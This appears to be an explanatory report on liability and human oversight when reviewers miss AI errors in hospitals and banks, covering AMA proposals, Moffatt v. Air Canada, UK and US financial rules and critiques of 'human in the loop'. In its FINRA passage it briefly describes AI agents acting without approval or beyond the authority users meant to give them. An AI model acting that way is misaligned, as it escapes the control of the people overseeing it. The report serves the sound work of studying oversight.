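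Under the AI Act, a lender will have to complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system to assess credit. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe this as a structured check of how the system may affect people's rights. The assessment must cover the planned human oversight, and the lender must notify the supervisory authority of the results but need not publish them.

US mortgage data comes closest to a usable public record. Most larger lenders must report to regulators their decision on each application, the reasons for any denial and the result from any automated underwriting software, so regulators can calculate how often a lender's decision differed from the software's recommendation. The public version omits that recommendation, and neither version records whether a person reviewed the application.

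To show that its reviewers make a difference, a lender could publish how many applications it refused automatically, how many of those refusals customers contested and how many it reversed. As with insurance denials, its analysts would also need to judge a random sample of refusals afresh, to cover those that nobody contested.

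## Who answers for an error the reviewer missed

Someone harmed by an AI mistake that a reviewer approved can usually hold somebody responsible, but who that is depends heavily on the industry. In a US hospital, the physician who approved the mistake is usually the first to be held responsible. At a bank, the customer claims against the bank, and the employee who passed on the mistake seldom faces a claim. The main US physicians' group now wants the law to shift responsibility toward hospitals and developers. Financial regulators in Britain and the US have focused more on who inside a firm supervises the AI.

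### A wrong dose and a wrong deadline

Suppose a patient takes methotrexate once a week for arthritis. An AI prepares her renewal but changes the schedule to the same dose daily, and her physician approves it. Daily methotrexate can shut down the bone marrow, and she ends up in intensive care.

Suppose a British bank customer asks how long she has to dispute a card payment. The bank's AI drafts an answer of 180 days, but the limit is 120. An agent reads the draft and sends it. The customer files her claim on day 150 and loses £900.

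| | Wrong dose | Wrong deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Physician: malpractice claim, complaint to the licensing board | Agent: discipline at work, rarely a claim from the customer |
| Deployer | Hospital: for its employees' negligence, and for choosing or running the AI carelessly | Bank: for what its staff and software tell customers |
| Developer | Claim that the software was defective, or a payment under its contract with the hospital | Mostly a payment under its contract with the bank |

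A physician personally owes the patient a duty of care and can lose his licence. A bank's customer service agent speaks for the bank, so a customer has little reason to pursue the agent personally. In Britain, the customer can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer, and the service decides complaints against firms, not their employees.

### What malpractice law expects of the physician

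A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the physician fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague in the same field, and that this caused her injury. That test normally stays the same when an AI helped prepare the order. The physician in the methotrexate case is in a weak position, because weekly dosing is well known and his screen showed the word "daily".

A reviewer has a stronger defense if the error he missed was not visible to him. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a concern of the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, that an AI may make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to check what information the AI used. A court would then have to decide whether a careful physician would have opened the laboratory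 record anyway.

Who answers for a missed error depends partly on what other physicians do. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the standard for a prudent psychiatrist increasingly includes how she oversees AI. But a physician sued over an error like those in the message simulation could argue that most of his colleagues would have missed it too. A court might still find the common practice careless. If it did not, the patient would need a claim against someone else.

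A patient harmed by an error the reviewer missed can sue the hospital and the developer in the same case. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, but many US physicians work as independent contractors, and then the patient may have to show that the hospital itself was careless. Suing the developer can be harder. Bettelheim describes an Alabama case in which a family sued after a patient died following the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement, which the family had presumably never seen, left final medical decisions to doctors.

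State medical boards, which license physicians, have also placed responsibility first on the physician. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make physicians solely liable for harm from these tools. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard professor of health law, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. The federation's principles can influence discipline, but they don't determine who pays damages.

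### What the AMA proposes

In late October 2026 the AMA published an issue brief that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy it. The AMA said the framework would protect patients and support responsible innovation. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the brief's argument that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. In November the AMA called for state and federal laws that would divide responsibility this way.

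| | Usual position now | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Must meet the standard of care, whoever or whatever prepared the order | Protection from liability if she used the AI as intended |
| Hospital, insurer or other organisation | Answers for its employees and for its own carelessness | Also answers for harmful errors when it required staff to use a particular AI product |
| Developer | Often limits its liability by contract | Must carry adequate liability insurance, disclose the product's limits and performance, and answer for harm the product causes |

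The phrase "as intended" will probably cause the most argument. If the developer's instructions tell physicians to verify every dose, the methotrexate physician did not use the product as intended, so he loses his protection. A developer could put that instruction in every manual. On a looser reading, the law would protect a physician who clicked "accept" without looking. To work, the law would have to define intended use by what a physician can reasonably check with the time and information available.

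Ehrenfeld told Law360 that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. For methotrexate, that is at least partly the developer or the hospital, because either could set the software to block a daily order unless the physician confirms a diagnosis that calls for one. That rule would protect every patient without relying on the physician to notice the mistake each time. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, has long recommended a weekly default for the drug.

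Patients could receive less compensation, though, if a law protected physicians without making anyone else pay. Suppose a jury puts the patient's loss at $1 million and assigns half the blame to the physician, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, a law that simply excused the physician would cost the patient $500,000. The AMA's proposals on insurance and mandatory tools could prevent this loss, but only if legislators passed them together with the protection.

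The AMA is also an interested party, and it has resisted new duties for physicians before. In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, it objected to a federal rule that could penalise physicians for relying on algorithms that discriminate. But according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one speaker at an AMA event said that physicians using AI should understand they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", though he wanted developers to disclose exactly what their tools can and can't do.

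### Hospitals, developers and their contracts

Hospitals agree with the AMA more about developers' responsibility than about their own. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI performs, because they find it hard to spot flaws inside a "black box". Under the AMA's proposal, a hospital that ordered its physicians to use such a product would still be responsible for the harm. That seems fair, since a physician who can't refuse a tool has less control over it than the hospital that bought it.

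AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, has asked the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. This objection is more to regulation than to the AMA's plan for liability. Developers also have a good argument about liability. They can't see every local change, and a dose calculator that works properly will give a wrong answer if the hospital connects it to an out-of-date record of patients' weights.

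Contracts settle much of the liability before any patient is hurt. A hospital may ask the developer for an **indemnity**, a promise to cover its costs if someone sues over the AI. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that AI vendors may resist broad indemnities, and a developer with more bargaining power may demand one from the hospital instead. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Small practices are probably the most exposed because they can't negotiate as large hospital groups can. Physicians Practice (2026) describes broad vendor disclaimers as standard and says that many practices sign without knowing what happens if an AI recommendation contributes to a clinical error.

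A revised Product Liability Directive will treat developers more strictly for software placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss. It could therefore help a European patient who received the wrong dose, but a customer who lost €900 because of a wrong deadline would still have to rely on her claim against the bank.

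### When an AI speaks for the company

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's bad advice, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns an airline. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But it linked to another page on the same website, where the airline stated that it did not give such refunds after travel.

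Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, disagreed and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

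The ruling does not bind other courts, even in Canada. But the bank customer's case looks stronger than Moffatt's, because an employee sent her the wrong deadline, while nobody at the airline had reviewed the chatbot's answer before he read it. To escape responsibility, the bank would have to argue that neither its software nor its employee represented it.

In a later financial case, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had not properly tested its AI lending models for unfair effects on groups such as Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement left the legal questions undecided, but the regulator did hold the lender responsible for its model.

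Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are increasingly holding the companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. The Alabama case shows that a developer can still avoid liability if its customer has agreed to make the final decision.

### Making a senior manager answerable

The bank customer may get her £900 back without anyone at the bank finding out why the AI gave the wrong deadline. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms, lets British regulators look beyond the individual complaint. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can act against the manager personally, but they must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position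 could reasonably have taken.

One wrong answer would rarely be enough for the regulator to penalize the manager. She would find it harder to defend herself if 40 customers had complained about the same wrong deadline over three months and nobody had corrected it. The regulator can fine or ban her, and the bank would still owe the customers compensation.

The debate in 2026 has been over what "reasonable" means when the firm uses AI. The FCA says the existing rules cover AI. In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happens. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should give about harm caused by AI.

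A manager can have staff test a model's answers against the bank's own rules every week without knowing how the model chose "180 days." She could reasonably worry about being blamed for a model nobody can fully explain, and guidance that described such tests would help her more than a general reminder that she is accountable.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, gives guidance on AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. The report warns that agents may act without a person's approval or exceed the authority the user meant to give them, and that it may be hard to trace how an agent reached a result through several steps. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to record what agents do, and how to restrict their actions.

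The report creates no new duties. FINRA's supervision rule already requires a brokerage firm to assign a supervisor to each registered representative, a person licensed to deal with customers. An AI agent is not a registered representative, so the firm has to decide who supervises it. If the firm leaves supervision to whichever employee started the agent, that person may be a junior analyst with no authority to turn it off.

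### BNY's digital employees

BNY, a New York bank that holds and moves assets for other institutions, gives its AI agents human managers. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the bank had dozens of "digital employees" with their own logins. Some fixed weaknesses in code, and others validated payment instructions. BNY assigned each one to a team, which limits the information it can access. By October 2025 the bank reported having more than 100.

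When each agent has a separate login, investigators can see which login was used if a payment goes wrong, and who was in charge of that login. The manager can also suspend one agent without locking out the whole team.

A manager may be able to check only part of a digital employee's work. Suppose it validates 2,000 payment instructions a day. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 11 reviewers, on the working hours assumed earlier. One manager could check a sample and investigate unusual payments, which would make her a human on the loop. If the bank blamed her for every bad payment, it would be holding her responsible for 2,000 decisions a day, most of which she never saw.

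### The reviewer as a shield

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of scapegoat a **moral crumple zone**, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her 2019 article on the idea, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

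The methotrexate physician could easily end up in the same position. The developer can point to a licence that leaves decisions to physicians, and the hospital can point to his click approving the order. Neither has to explain why the software offered a daily dose, or how many other orders he had to approve that hour.

Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that requiring people to oversee public agencies' algorithms lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. He reviewed policies of this kind and found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. He would make an agency show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before it uses either. A hospital could offer that kind of evidence by publishing the results of planted-error tests.

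Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, apply the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its careless use to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They also note that an EU proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role, which gave companies a legal incentive to say a person was involved without explaining what that person did.

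As part of their evidence, Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues infer from this that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but that doesn't follow. If a physician is right 80% of the time, an AI 90%, and the two together 86%, the pair does worse than the AI but better than the physician alone. The review supports their narrower point that adding a person doesn't automatically make decisions better.

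Blaming the reviewer protects some institutions more than others. A hospital that employs the physician generally has to pay for his negligence, so blaming him may protect its reputation but won't spare it the payment. The bank can't escape the customer's claim by blaming its agent either. Developers gain the most, as in Alabama, along with hospitals whose physicians are independent contractors. Even when the institution pays, a physician may face his licensing board and an agent may lose her job.

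### Why keep a responsible professional

Many physicians want this responsibility. In *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026), Johnetta Blakely, a cancer specialist at Tennessee Oncology, argues that a physician must review any high-stakes order and make the final click. "If my name is on an order, it's my responsibility" to make sure it was right for the patient, she said.

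A physician who could lose their licence has a strong reason to read the order, and the patient can question someone who is able to change the treatment. A developer's insurance policy provides neither that incentive nor a person to question. Protecting reviewers from all liability might also make them less careful, although there is no direct evidence on this.

Blakely's argument is strongest if the physician really can refuse. But it doesn't show that personal responsibility makes people catch more errors. The physicians in the message simulation presumably knew they would answer for such replies in their own clinics. Responsibility gives a reviewer a motive to look carefully, but it doesn't supply the missing kidney result or more time.

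Her view and the critics' view are compatible if each party answers for what it controls. If the methotrexate physician had the patient's record, enough time and the power to reject the order, he should bear much of the responsibility. If the hospital expected him to approve 200 orders an hour, it should bear most of the responsibility, because it chose to give him only 18 seconds for each. Courts could tell these cases apart only if the hospital kept the kind of review records suggested earlier for banks.

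Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users now carry almost all the burden of oversight, although developers and deployers should share it. They warn of "approval fatigue", in which people facing one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and build displays that help people follow what an agent is doing. They also want deployers to train reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and keep their professional skills in use. In Europe, the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to do some of this. The paper argues for these measures without testing them, but a court could use a similar list when asking what a careful hospital would have done.

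### Oversight after launch

Even a hospital that chooses its AI carefully has to keep checking it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. The researchers proposed a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance.

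Yesil's title is stronger than this finding supports. A study of how a hospital built and launched a tool may not mention that physicians meet monthly to review the tool's mistakes. There are also only twelve studies, and even if they were a random sample of all such studies, up to about 22% of the rest could report formal oversight. The result still fits the gap in monitoring that UK regulators found at financial firms.

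Yesil warns that health systems without structured monitoring risk "full legal liability" when a tool fails. "Full" is probably too strong, since a court could also blame the physician or the developer. But a patient could reasonably argue that a hospital was careless if it never checked whether its AI had become less accurate, and pointing to its physicians' oversight would be a weak defense. A physician can correct a mistaken daily dose of methotrexate without knowing that colleagues corrected the same mistake twice that week. Someone at the hospital has to collect those corrections and have the authority to suspend the tool.
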